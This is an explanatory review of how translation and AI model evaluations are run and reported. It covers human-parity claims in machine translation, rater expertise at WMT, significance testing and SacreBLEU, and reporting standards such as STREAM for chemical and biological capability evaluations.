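WMT planned to combine contrastive evaluation with dynamic sampling in 2026. Dynamic sampling shows raters the weaker systems less and less, which leaves more of their time for systems that are close in quality. It also means that good systems increasingly appear beside other good ones. Zouhar and colleagues found that showing a stronger translation beside another has a very small but consistent effect on the other's score, so the organisers need to check that this effect stays small.

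### What expert raters notice

In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Markus Freitag and colleagues had professional translators re-examine WMT20 translations from English to German and from Chinese to English. The ten sets of translations for each direction included human translations as well as output from the best systems. The translators saw whole documents and marked errors using MQM.

The resulting ranking differed substantially from WMT's original one, which relied largely on crowd workers, and it put the human translations clearly ahead of the machine translations. Some learned metrics agreed with the experts better than the crowd workers did, so when a metric and a group of raters disagree, the raters may be wrong. Because the study changed the protocol as well as the raters, the new ranking doesn't show how much expertise contributed on its own. Freitag and colleagues therefore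 also collected ratings from experts and crowd workers on a simple seven-point scale.

Skilled raters can still disagree about what counts as an error. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compares WMT's ESA annotations with those of highly skilled professional translators using a new protocol called RATE. The translators marked 90% of the errors that WMT's annotators marked, but WMT's annotators marked only 21% of those the translators marked. This suggests that WMT's annotators miss many errors. However, anyone who marks more text will cover more of other people's marks, and the overlap doesn't show how many of the extra marks are real errors rather than preferences.

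### Microsoft's parity claim

In March 2018 Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their system had reached human parity in translating news from Chinese into English. Their paper, *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, gives two definitions of parity. Under the first, a machine achieves parity if a bilingual person judges its translation equal in quality to a human one. The second, which they tested, requires "no statistically significant difference between human quality scores" for the machine and human translations of a test set.

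The first definition requires equal quality, while the second requires only that a test find no difference. A small or careless test can easily miss a real difference.

Microsoft used the 2,001 Chinese sentences of the WMT17 news test. The team doubted the quality of the existing human translations and commissioned new ones. Bilingual crowd workers then used direct assessment to score single sentences, shown in random order, against the source text. They rated nine sets of translations, three by humans and six by machines. The scores of the best system, a combination called COMBO-6, did not differ significantly from those of the new professional translation.

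This was accepted practice at the time, and Microsoft published its translations and ratings. Two groups of researchers soon used them to retest the claim.

### Source texts that were already translations

Only half of the Chinese sentences had originally been written in Chinese. The rest were translations of English news, which Microsoft's system then translated back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler and more uniform than original writing, a style researchers call "translationese". In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) counted the different words in samples of equal length from each half and found 13% more in the original Chinese.

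They then asked two professional translators and three language-technology researchers to rank three English translations of each sentence, one from Microsoft's human translation, one from COMBO-6 and one from Google Translate. The raters saw the sentences in order, with the source sentences before and after each one. The table gives the results on TrueSkill, a rating system developed for games that turns many pairwise comparisons into one score for each competitor.

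| Judgments included | Human | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts originally in Chinese | 1.94 | 1.20 | −3.14 |
| Texts originally in English | 0.77 | 1.06 | −1.83 |
| Original Chinese, professional translators | 2.25 | 1.20 | −3.46 |
| Original Chinese, researchers | 1.32 | 0.94 | −2.27 |

The human translation was significantly better than Microsoft's on texts originally written in Chinese, but not on those originally written in English. The second group came from only eight documents, so this comparison alone would be weak evidence. Toral and colleagues therefore also reanalysed Microsoft's own crowd ratings for just the sentences originally written in Chinese, and again found the human translation significantly better. The original claim thus depended partly on the choice of texts, even with Microsoft's raters and procedure.

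The professional translators saw a larger difference than the researchers and agreed with each other more. Toral and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is (A − E) / (1 − E), where A is the share of judgments on which raters agree and E is the share expected by chance. Kappa was 0.254 for the professionals and 0.130 for the researchers. Both figures are low, and they come from very few people. Because the researchers were not crowd workers, the experiment doesn't directly show how Microsoft's raters compared with professionals.

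### Sentences and whole articles

Translators can keep a name consistent throughout an article. COMBO-6 translated each sentence separately, and in one article it called the same event the "Ullambana Cultural Festival" and then the "Python Cultural Festival". A rater who sees only the second sentence, without the Chinese, has no reason to object.

In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) compared professional translators' judgments of single sentences with their judgments of whole articles. All the source texts were originally written in Chinese. One group saw the source and two translations, and chose the translation that better conveyed the source's meaning (adequacy). The other group saw only the translations and chose the one in better English (fluency). To catch careless raters, they included some translations with scrambled words.

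| Question | Text shown | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Adequacy | Whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Fluency | Single sentences | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| Fluency | Whole articles | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

The preference for the human translation was significant in every row except the first, which is closest to Microsoft's test. So replacing crowd workers with professionals was not enough to reveal a difference in adequacy when raters saw isolated sentences.

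One result being significant and another not doesn't prove that the two differ, so the difference needs its own test. For adequacy, the sentence and article results do differ. Leaving out ties, the human translation won 46% of the sentence comparisons and 58% of the article comparisons, and a simple test gives a p-value of about 0.01. For fluency, the same test gives about 0.16, so the apparent effect of context there could be chance. Even the p-value for adequacy is somewhat too low, because the test treats the ratings as independent when they came from a handful of people.

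The larger WMT translation contest produced similar evidence. At WMT18, an English-to-Czech system scored significantly higher than the human translation, though the organisers warned against calling this parity. WMT19 used only texts originally written in English and gave raters the context, and the human translation scored significantly higher than the same system. The human lead was largest when raters scored whole documents.

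### The human translation as a moving target

A system can reach parity with a poor translator. Toral and colleagues found mistranslations and grammatical errors, such as "Take a look of the astounding architecture", in Microsoft's human translations. They suspected that the work involved inexperienced translators or machine output.

For *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), Läubli, Castilho and colleagues ordered a second professional translation from another company, which had a native English speaker revise it. One of the researchers then checked 150 sentences from each version without knowing which was which. Microsoft's human translation had errors in 81 sentences, the second translation in 103 and the machine translation system COMBO-6 in 118. The second translation left out meaning more often than the other two, apparently because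 the reviser had cut details to make the English smoother.

Professional raters also judged the second translation less adequate than the first. From this and the second translation's comparison with COMBO-6, the researchers concluded that heavy editing can make a human translation indistinguishable from a machine's in accuracy. Their figures support this for whole articles but not for single sentences. Raters preferred the second human translation for 46.6% of sentences and the machine's for 34.6%, a difference that would be significant in a simple test on 416 ratings.

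The sentence results also form a circle. Raters slightly preferred COMBO-6 to the first human translation, the first human translation to the second, and the second to COMBO-6. The first preference was not significant, and the groups of raters differed, so this isn't a real paradox. But it shows how much a verdict on parity can depend on a few raters and one translation company.

### Absence of a significant difference

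*Statistical Power and Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (Graham, Haddow and Koehn, 2020) raised another problem with the definition. A test's power is its chance of detecting a difference that exists. With too few ratings, a test has low power, so a system can "achieve parity" simply because the test was unlikely to detect a difference.

Suppose raters who have a preference choose the human translation 55% of the time. The sentence test for adequacy had 189 such choices, and with that many, a standard significance test would detect this preference only about a quarter of the time. Raising the chance to 80% would take about 800 choices. To test parity better, researchers would first state how large a difference matters, then collect enough ratings to rule out anything larger.

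Graham and colleagues also recommended leaving texts that had already been translated out of future tests. WMT had adopted this by 2019.

Microsoft's result did meet its second definition, and COMBO-6 was far better than the Google system of the time. But the claim that COMBO-6 matched professional translators of Chinese news did not hold up in the reassessments. Läubli and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that the reassessments were also limited, because they covered one translation direction and one kind of text and used only a few raters.

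### The recommendations and WMT25

The 2020 paper makes five recommendations. WMT25 followed some more closely than others.

| Recommendation | Practice at WMT25 |
|---|---|
| Use professional translators as raters | Followed for some language pairs |
| Evaluate documents, not isolated sentences | Raters scored passages within their documents |
| Evaluate fluency as well as adequacy | One overall score under ESA; separate types of error under MQM |
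| Don't edit reference translations heavily for fluency | Several agencies produced the references, with varying results |
| Use texts originally written in the source language | Followed |

Two of the main objections from 2018, about translated source texts and missing context, are now weak, but those about raters and the quality of the human translation are still strong. The texts cover more domains than before, but not specialist ones such as medicine and law.

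### Where human translations rank now

In 2024, Kocmi and colleagues placed the human translation in the top group in 7 of 11 language pairs. The top group is the set of leading entries that significance tests don't clearly separate. In 2025, the human translation was in the top group in 6 of 15 pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched or beat it in 10.

MQM campaigns seem to show the same decline. Kim and colleagues found that a human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, and in none of the three in 2024. Adding the two pairs for which WMT25 used MQM makes the trend less clear. The table gives the rank of the human translation among all rated entries. English to German had two human translations in 2022 and 2024.

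| Language pair | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 1st and 3rd of 16 | 1st of 13 | 6th and 9th of 19 | – |
| English to Russian | 1st of 16 | – | – | – |
| English to Chinese | 1st of 13 | – | – | – |
| Hebrew to English | – | 1st of 13 | – | – |
| Chinese to English | – | 12th of 16 | – | – |
| English to Spanish | – | – | 8th of 15 | – |
| Japanese to Chinese | – | – | 2nd of 15 | 1st of 19 |
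| English to Korean | – | – | – | 1st of 19, level with two systems |

Machines improved over these years, but the translators, raters, texts and languages also changed. The human translation from Japanese to Chinese moved up from second place, but not because people had become better at translating. The 2025 texts were harder, which may have helped the human translator, and the translation was a new one.

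### Who rated the WMT25 translations

The evidence that machines have overtaken people looks different when the language pairs are grouped by who rated the translations. Kocmi and colleagues list professional translators or linguists as raters for six of the 15 pairs that had a human translation. For the other nine, the raters were either a paid crowd of bilingual speakers or a group of linguists, researchers and students recruited by Charles University. The table compares the human translation with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

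| Raters | Pairs | Human ranked higher | No significant difference | Gemini ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional translators or linguists | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Paid crowd or mixed university group | 9 | 1 | 0 | 8 |

The human came out ahead in only one pair in the second row, English to Egyptian Arabic, where many systems wrote the wrong variety of Arabic. One of Gemini's eight wins was in Maasai, where the ratings are unreliable.

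This is the pattern to expect if less experienced raters overlook the machine's errors, as they did in 2018. But the language pairs also differed in which agency translated the texts and in how well systems handle the language, so the table can't show that the raters caused the pattern. To find out, WMT could have professionals rerate a sample from the nine other pairs.

Professional raters don't always favour the human translation either. From English to Chinese, several systems scored significantly higher than the human, although Gemini did not. From English to Japanese, the human translation ranked first in the official results, but Zouhar and colleagues had professional translators re-rate part of the data. It then came fifth of ten when raters saw one translation at a time and third when they saw three or four. The new study left out fiction and included fewer systems, but every system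 that outscored the human translation had ranked below it in the official results.

The number of raters also matters. For Czech to German and English to Czech, a single annotator produced all the ratings. Gemini beat the human translation by 7.9 points in the first pair and 4.2 in the second. The significance tests treat each passage as separate evidence, so they can rule out luck in the choice of passages as the reason for these leads, but not an annotator's personal taste.

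A re-annotation of some of the Serbian results supports a more moderate conclusion. A researcher with translation experience found that the official annotators had left some non-existent words unmarked and marked some correct passages as errors. The researcher re-annotated 40 documents, marking especially natural and idiomatic passages as well as errors. The human translation, sixth in the official ranking, now looked about as good as GPT-4.1's and Shy-hunyuan-MT's. About 4.2% of its words were in idiomatic passages, compared with about 3.5% for Gemini, but Gemini still had fewer errors and a better overall score.

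This is only one person's judgment, but it suggests that better ratings would narrow some of the machines' leads without removing them all. Gemini won in the Czech pairs even though the human translators had an advantage on speech, where they worked from corrected transcripts while the systems received automatic ones with errors.

### Which people the machine has matched

An agency's translation for WMT is a reasonable sample of ordinary professional work, but not of the best human work. Kocmi and colleagues point out that these translations may contain errors and don't go through the same revision as a sworn legal translation or a published novel. "Better than the human reference" therefore means better than what one agency produced for these texts with the pay and time it had.

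A company with its own specialist translators needs a different comparison. Fischer and Läubli (2020), in *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?*, ran one at an insurance company, using systems trained on the company's texts and terminology. They randomly mixed human and machine translations of successive segments, mostly single sentences, from German documents. Ten in-house translators marked the errors and corrected the text. The researchers told the translators it was all machine translation so that they would judge the text rather than guess who had written it.

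| Translation from German into | Human segments that raters edited | Machine segments that raters edited |
|---|---|---|
| English | 13.3% | 24.7% |
| French | 28.3% | 37.8% |
| Italian | 26.6% | 20.2% |

The human translation needed significantly fewer edits in English and French, but the difference in Italian was not significant. Missing content, typography and terminology did not differ significantly in any language. In English, however, terminology was wrong in 15 of 150 machine-translated segments and 8 of 150 human-translated ones. A test this small can't show that the two were equally reliable, and nearly twice as many wrong terms would matter to an insurer. Mixing the two translations may also have created inconsistencies that neither had by itself, since they sometimes used different words for the same term.

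The study shows that a specialised system could come close to human quality in a narrow field as early as 2020, even though the broader claim about news had failed. Its measure is also useful to companies, because a manager can work out the cost of editing an extra tenth of the segments more easily than the cost of a two-point difference on a scale from 0 to 100.

Comparing machines with people will be harder with WMT's 2026 data. The organisers encouraged translators to start from machine output when preparing references, and many language pairs have no human reference. Other references are what WMT calls pseudo-references, which are selected from machine translations and checked automatically. A system that beats a reference made in either of these ways has not beaten a person working alone, and the comparison may favour the system whose output the translator started from. These references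 can still be useful for scoring systems, and correcting a good machine translation may well produce a better text than translating from scratch.

### Expert baselines for AI

AI developers often report that a model has outperformed experts. The experts' result on the same test is called a human baseline, and it raises the same questions as a reference translation. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines in *Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous & Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations*. They concluded that the methods were neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support reliable comparisons between people and models. Their recommendations include stating which population the participants represent, recruiting enough participants, testing people and models under comparable conditions, and reporting how the baseline was collected.

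The right comparison group depends on the claim. In the *Virology Capabilities Test*, o3 scored about twice as high as expert virologists. Experts are a sensible baseline for the claim that a model can give expert advice. For the claim that it could help a novice make a weapon, the more important comparison is between novices who have the model and novices who don't, as in Anthropic's weapons trial. Evaluators should also report how long the experts had and how motivated they were. If the experts gave up on difficult questions after a few minutes, their average score would be a poor measure of what they could do in their own laboratories.

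Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026) compares AI models with experts on a skill that depends more on judgment than on knowledge. In each of its eight open-ended AI research tasks, the participant designs experiments, a fixed coding agent runs them, and the participant draws conclusions. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing power as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts.

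Giving everyone the same coding agent is a good way to equalise conditions, because otherwise a model could win just by writing code faster. This arrangement may still suit the model better, since some of the experts were probably less used to working through an agent. Measuring computing power also avoids much of the disagreement between raters that makes translation results hard to interpret.

Using the best of several human attempts sets a higher standard, because the best attempt is ahead partly by luck, as with the 128 translations. WMT usually has one human translation per text, so the machine has to beat only a single attempt. For the same reason, a model's result needs to come from a typical attempt, or at least be reported with the number of attempts.

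*TasteVal* is therefore good evidence that Opus 5.5 could choose experiments more efficiently than strong human competitors on these eight tasks. A laboratory deciding whether to let a model direct its research would also need to know how the model chooses questions, how often it draws wrong conclusions and how it does on projects that last for months. The laboratory could find out by giving similar projects to the model and some of its own researchers, then having other researchers review the results without knowing who directed each project.

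## Reporting uncertainty and making results comparable

Two systems rarely get the same average score, whoever scores the translations. Readers need to know whether the difference would hold on different test texts and whether both scores were calculated the same way.

### Resampling a test set

Translating and scoring hundreds of new test sets would show how much the gap between two systems' scores varies, but it would cost far too much. *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation* (Koehn, 2004) describes how to get a good approximation from a single test set using paired bootstrap resampling.

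Suppose systems A and B translate four passages. A scores 6, 3 and 1 points higher than B on the first three and 4 points lower on the last, so its average lead is 1.5 points. A program draws four times at random from these passages, putting each one back before the next draw, so it may pick some more than once and others not at all. It then checks which system has the higher average on the passages it drew, and repeats this, typically 1,000 times.

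| Passages drawn | A's total lead | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 3, 4 | 6 + 6 + 1 − 4 = 9 | A |
| 2, 3, 4, 4 | 3 + 1 − 4 − 4 = −4 | B |
| 1, 2, 2, 4 | 6 + 3 + 3 − 4 = 8 | A |

With only four passages, there are 256 equally likely draws, and A wins 203 of them, or 79%. Researchers usually require 95%, so this test doesn't establish that A is better. On a test of 40 passages with the same mix of leads, A would win more than 99% of the draws.

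The program recalculates both systems' BLEU scores on every draw because BLEU pools its counts over the whole test set. Koehn used resampling because the usual formula for a confidence interval works only for averages of sentence scores. The same draws also give an interval for one system, which is the range of its 1,000 scores after the program drops the 25 highest and 25 lowest.

Koehn checked the method on 30,000 sentences, treating the scores on the full set as the truth. The systems translated the same texts into English from different languages. The Spanish system scored 2 BLEU points higher than the Danish one, and the bootstrap showed a significant lead in 65 of 100 sets of 300 sentences. The Portuguese system scored only half a point higher than the Danish one, and just 13 of the 100 sets gave a significant result. One of those 13 wrongly favoured the Danish system.

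Of the 100-sentence test sets, 7% significantly favoured the Portuguese system and 2% the Danish one, so about two in nine significant results were wrong. A 95% test therefore doesn't guarantee that 95% of significant results are right. Significant results are more likely to be wrong when the true difference and the test set are both small.

Scores also depend on how the test sentences are chosen. The Spanish system's scores ranged from 21 to 37 on blocks of 300 consecutive sentences, but only from 27 to 31 on sets spread across the whole collection. Neighbouring sentences tend to share a topic and style, so a block of them contains less information than its size suggests. A bootstrap that draws single sentences ignores this, so drawing whole documents is safer. WMT25's English fiction all came from one story, so resampling it can't show how a system would handle another author. The bootstrap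 also can't measure uncertainty when a model fails every task, because every draw then contains only failures.

### Ranking many systems

WMT compares many systems at once, so its organisers test every pair for a significant difference and use the results to give each system a range of ranks. A system's best possible rank is one more than the number of systems that are significantly better than it. Its worst possible rank is the total number of systems minus the number that are significantly worse.

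Suppose there are five systems, A to E. A is significantly better than C, D and E but not B. B and C are significantly better than D and E, and no other differences are significant.

| System | Significantly better systems | Significantly worse systems | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 1–2 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1–3 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 2–3 |
| D | 3 | 0 | 4–5 |
| E | 3 | 0 | 4–5 |

The organisers draw a line between two groups only where every system above it is significantly better than every system below it. Here A, B and C form one group, and D and E form another. A and C share a group even though A is significantly better than C, because the test can't separate B from either of them. A developer therefore can't claim that a system is as good as the winner just because it is in the top group.

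Running many tests also produces false differences. Eighteen systems make 153 pairs, and if all the systems were equally good, a 5% threshold would still yield seven or eight significant differences on average. *Déjà Vu* (Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues, 2025) notes that WMT has used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 153 tests, the threshold would fall from 5% to about 0.03%, but the tests would miss more real differences.

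### How large a BLEU lead has to be

A significant difference in BLEU may not be a difference in quality. According to the blog post *Statistical significance testing* (2020), it can be "laughably easy" to get a significant result with the bootstrap, and the WMT24 results support this. The table compares the BLEU leads needed for 80% confidence of a significant bootstrap result with the leads, given earlier, needed for 80% confidence of a significant difference in professional ratings.

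| Direction | Significant in BLEU | Significant in human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| English to German | 0.97 | 5.4 |
| English to Spanish | 0.93 | 11 |
| Japanese to Chinese | 0.89 | 1.4 |

A lead of 1 point was usually enough to pass the bootstrap test in all three directions. From English to German, the lead had to be more than 5 points before researchers could be fairly confident that raters would see a difference. The figure of 11 for Spanish is very rough. When researchers left out one system at a time and predicted its comparisons from the others, the precision of the predictions for BLEU ranged from 0% to 100%.

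At WMT20, the NiuTrans system for Japanese to English scored 1.1 BLEU points higher than the Tohoku-AIP-NTT system, but human raters ranked the Tohoku system first. The BLEU lead was statistically significant under the bootstrap (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021, *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*).

### SacreBLEU and its signature

The bootstrap also assumes that both systems' scores come from the same calculation. For years, researchers compared published BLEU scores that came from different calculations. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) explains that BLEU depends on settings, including the number of reference translations, the treatment of zero counts and whether capital letters matter. For example, one system's English-to-Finnish output from WMT17 scored 22.04 with one reference and 25.25 with two.

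Tokenization, the splitting of text into words and punctuation marks, causes more trouble than any other setting. A program can treat "rich-text" as one word or as several, and the choice changes which word sequences can match. Post scored the same German-to-English translations with different ways of preparing the text and got scores from 31.2 to 33.0. Ignoring capital letters raised the highest score to 34.2. The total spread was 3 points, at a time when most papers reported improvements of 1 or 2.

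Readers often couldn't correct for this. Post examined seven influential papers and found the settings unclear in four, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Even the name of a test set could be ambiguous. The WMT14 English-to-German test has two versions, one with 2,737 sentences and one with 3,004, and many researchers didn't know this.

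Post wrote a program called SacreBLEU to solve these problems. It downloads the references itself and applies WMT's tokenization, so users can't alter the references. It also prints a signature, a short string of codes that records the settings. The table explains the codes in one of Post's examples.

| Part of the signature | Meaning |
|---|---|
| c.mixed | Capital letters count |
| l.en-de | English to German |
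| #.1 | One reference translation |
| s.exp | Exponential smoothing of zero counts |
| t.wmt14 | The WMT14 test set, in the shorter version |
| tok.13a | WMT's standard tokenization |
| v.1.2.10 | Version of SacreBLEU |

If two scores have the same signature, readers can compare them directly. The signature covers only the scoring, though, so researchers still have to report which version of a system produced the translations and how they trained it.

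### A review of 769 translation papers

Marie and colleagues examined how far researchers followed this kind of advice by reviewing 769 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences between 2010 and 2020. Each paper compared at least two translation systems.

| Practice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Used BLEU | 98.8% |
| Used only BLEU, with no other metric or human evaluation | 74.3% overall, 82.1% in 2019 and 2020 |
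| Tested statistical significance | 65.0% at its peak in 2011, with a sharp fall after 2016 |
| Compared their results with scores copied from earlier papers | Few before 2015, nearly 40% in 2019 and 2020 |
| Copied scores and compared systems that used different data | 38.5% in 2019 and 2020 |

In 2019 and 2020, 17.4% of the papers relied on BLEU alone, with copied scores, different data, no significance test and no SacreBLEU. Researchers had proposed 108 new metrics during the decade, but 89% of them never appeared in a translation paper at the conferences, apart from the papers that introduced them.

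Copying a score from another paper saves the work of rebuilding that paper's system, but it rules out a paired bootstrap, which needs the system's translations. It also makes differences in training data easy to miss. Marie and colleagues trained English-to-German systems that differed only in the maximum length of their training sentences. The BLEU score was 30.9 with a limit of 120 tokens and 26.6 with a limit of 60. Crediting such a gap to a new algorithm would be wrong, and many papers didn't mention this kind of filtering.

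In another experiment, the team replaced the last sentence of the Tohoku system's translations with a single token repeated 10,000 times. The BLEU score fell 6.8 points, from 25.5 to 18.7, but the bootstrap showed no significant difference.

This result correctly reflects that the entire gap depends on one sentence. When a program draws as many sentences as the test set contains, with replacement, it misses any given sentence about 37% of the time. In those draws the two sets of translations are identical, so the original can score higher in at most about 63% of all draws, far short of 95%. SacreBLEU also reports the length of the output relative to the reference, which would have exposed the problem, but papers rarely include it.

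Marie and colleagues propose four rules:

1. Use human raters or a metric that agrees with them better than BLEU does.
2. Test whether differences between scores are significant, however large they are.
3. Don't compare copied scores unless the tools guarantee that the calculation was the same.
4. When claiming that a method is better, train, tune and test all the systems on exactly the same data.

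A paper gets one point for each rule it follows, and the average score fell over the period. A low score means that a paper's evaluation gives weak support for its conclusion, which may still be true. The fourth rule is impractical for many comparisons today because outsiders don't know what data commercial language models were trained on. Researchers still need the rule when they credit an improvement to a new training method, though buyers choosing between finished products don't.

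BLEU has since lost much of its dominance. WMT25's automatic ranking used learned metrics and language-model judges, and Tencent relied mainly on two language-model judges for its 2026 models. But a judge's score depends on the model, its version, the instructions and how many times evaluators query it. If the company that runs the judge withdraws it, nobody can reproduce the old scores, whereas anyone can still run BLEU.

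Papers are still hard to compare. According to Kreutzer and colleagues, developers of multilingual models report FLORES-200 results with different metrics and sometimes don't say which languages they tested. Bean and colleagues found that statistical tests also remain uncommon in AI benchmark papers.

### From translation to multilingual language models

Kreutzer and colleagues argue that developers who test language models in many languages can borrow methods from translation research. The team works at Cohere and Google and includes Tom Kocmi from WMT. A Cohere model, Aya Expanse 8B, is one of the models compared in two of the three experiments described here.

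The first experiment tested the effect of translated prompts, since most multilingual benchmarks are translations of English ones. The researchers took prompts that people had written in five languages, machine-translated them into another language and back, and used GPT-4o to judge the answers of Aya Expanse 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B. On the original prompts, Aya's win rate was 18 percentage points higher than Gemma's. The table shows how much translation added to that lead.

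| Translator | Quality of the translated prompts (XCOMET) | Change in Aya's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 93.65 | +2 points |
| Command A | 92.80 | +5 points |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 90.57 | +14 points |
| NLLB | 90.03 | +6 points |

Kreutzer and colleagues say that translation raised the lead from 18 to 32 points on average. That 14-point rise matches only the results for prompts translated by Aya Expanse 32B, a larger version of one of the competitors. The average rise across all four translators is about 7 points, which could still change the result of a close contest. Translation quality can't fully explain the effect, because NLLB's translations scored lowest but had less than half the effect of Aya's.

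The second experiment compared Aya Expanse 8B with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B on 500 prompts in each of 23 languages. Cohere had already published this comparison without significance tests. Aya led by an average of 49 points, with results ranging from a 93-point lead in Hebrew to a 21-point deficit in English. A few prompts were enough to show a significant difference in Hebrew, but 300 were not enough in Chinese. Most of the multilingual test sets the team surveyed had fewer than 500 prompts per language, so many are probably too small to distinguish similar models.

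For the third experiment, the researchers re-ranked five models on a European leaderboard. Mixtral-8x7B came second when they averaged over all the languages, but fourth on those with fewer than 10 million speakers, such as Latvian and Estonian. An overall average would therefore be a poor guide for an Estonian company choosing between these models.

The team turned its findings into a checklist, which recommends prompts originally written in the language being tested. Developers who have to use translations should measure and report the quality of a sample. They should also test for significance, estimate whether the test set is large enough, and consider whether a difference is big enough for people to notice. According to Slator's *What AI Translation Can Do to Improve Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, the researchers also want developers to publish their exact prompts, evaluation code, model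 outputs and version details. The outputs are probably the most valuable, because others can later score them with a better metric or use them in a paired test against a new model.

### STREAM

Developers can't safely publish every output from a test of weapons-related knowledge, so outsiders depend heavily on the written report. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for what these reports should contain, developed with advice from 23 experts in government, industry, universities and civil society. The first version covers benchmarks for chemical and biological capabilities, but doesn't fully cover trials in which people work with and without a model, such as Anthropic's weapons trial.

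STREAM has 28 criteria in six categories. A report earns half a point on a criterion if it contains all of the minimum information, and a full point if it also contains all or most of the further details. The table gives one criterion from each category.

| Category | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability | Also the score ranges that would show this, the reasons for them and whether the evaluators set them in advance |
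| Test construction and grading | Whether anyone checked an automated grader against people or another grader | Also how closely they agreed and how much of the test the check covered |
| Elicitation | The prompting, sampling, tools and supporting software | Also detailed descriptions, time or token limits and sampling settings |
| Performance | A confidence interval or another measure of uncertainty | Also the number of runs |
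| Baseline | The number and qualifications of the people tested | Also how the evaluators recruited them and any likely bias |
| Interpretation | What results would have significantly changed the conclusion | Also whether the developer registered this in advance |

Not every criterion applies to every test. For example, an evaluator who uses only human graders doesn't have to describe an automated grader. The information has to appear in the model report itself, so a developer gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the benchmark's original paper.

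McCaslin and colleagues consider anything less than full marks insufficient for independent scrutiny. The standard covers only reporting, so a developer could get full marks for describing a badly designed test, but outsiders could then see what was wrong with it.

### How three model reports scored

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available in spring 2025.

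Of the 23 criteria in their summary, eight were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were partly met by at least one. No report met the other seven. All three reports lacked example questions, full details of elicitation and a concrete statement of what results would have changed the conclusion. For any single test, the Claude report met no more than 11 of 23 applicable criteria at least partly, and the Gemini report no more than 5 of 19. The o3 report met 11 of 20 for one test of laboratory protocols but only 8 of 22 for another test.

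Some gaps would be easy to fill, because another company had already done so. Google gave confidence intervals for the *Virology Capabilities Test* but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals.

Three people who also helped write STREAM assigned these grades, though they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. All three reports appeared before the standard did, so the grades reflect early practice. Reed and colleagues thought reports were becoming more detailed. In cybersecurity, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes a system card that gives the number of private challenges (23), the size of the simulated networks (25 to 50 computers) and the tools available to the model.

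### One model, two scores

Leaving out the setup can make a result misleading. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, which suggests that the newer model was no better. OpenAI used a version in which models had to choose a single correct answer. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that helped create the test, recommends a harder version in which models have to identify every correct answer. On that version, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

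Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have reached its ceiling. The questions also differed slightly, so the answer format may not be the full explanation. OpenAI disclosed the format, and SecureBio published its recommendation only later, so this was not concealment. But few readers would have known that the format could hide an improvement.

Developers can also adapt the prompts and tools to their own model. Suppose model A scores 95% on a reasoning test with a setup adapted for it, but 70% on the standard setup, where model B scores 80%. Comparing A's 95% with B's 80% would put A 15 points ahead, although A is 10 points behind when both use the standard setup.

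Both of A's scores would be correct. The standard setup gives the fairer comparison between the two models, although it may still suit one of them better. The adapted setup is better evidence of what A can do. Testers looking for dangerous capabilities need the score from the adapted setup, since an attacker can adapt a setup too. To compare the two models at their best, evaluators would have to put similar effort into adapting the setup for B.

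An equivalent of the SacreBLEU signature for AI models would have to record much more, including the model version, prompts, tools and supporting software, number of attempts, time or token limits, and any active safeguards. Recent guidance addresses some of this. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, covers elicitation experiments and how to write, run and debug automated tests. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common way to present results, and the project's website lets anyone report a wrong or missing number. Neither provides a way to recover settings that a developer never recorded.

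### STREAM and the translation guidelines

The translation column combines the four rules from Marie and colleagues with Post's advice on SacreBLEU.

| Subject | Translation guidelines | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | The exact test set, usually public | Number of items, answer format and an example |
| Scoring | A better metric than BLEU, or human raters; the signature for BLEU | Origin of the answer key, the graders and how well they agree |
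| Uncertainty | A significance test | A confidence interval and the number of runs |
| Comparison | Scores computed in the same way | A human baseline and its conditions, or a reason for leaving it out |
| System | The same data for all systems, when the claim is about a method | Model version, safeguards and elicitation |
| Interpretation | No separate rule | Results that would have changed the conclusion, disagreements and time for review |

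The difference in the last row makes sense. A translation paper usually claims that one system is better than another, and it is fairly obvious what result would refute that. A developer testing for a dangerous capability has to decide whether a model exceeds some level. If nobody set that level beforehand, the developer can choose an interpretation that fits the result.

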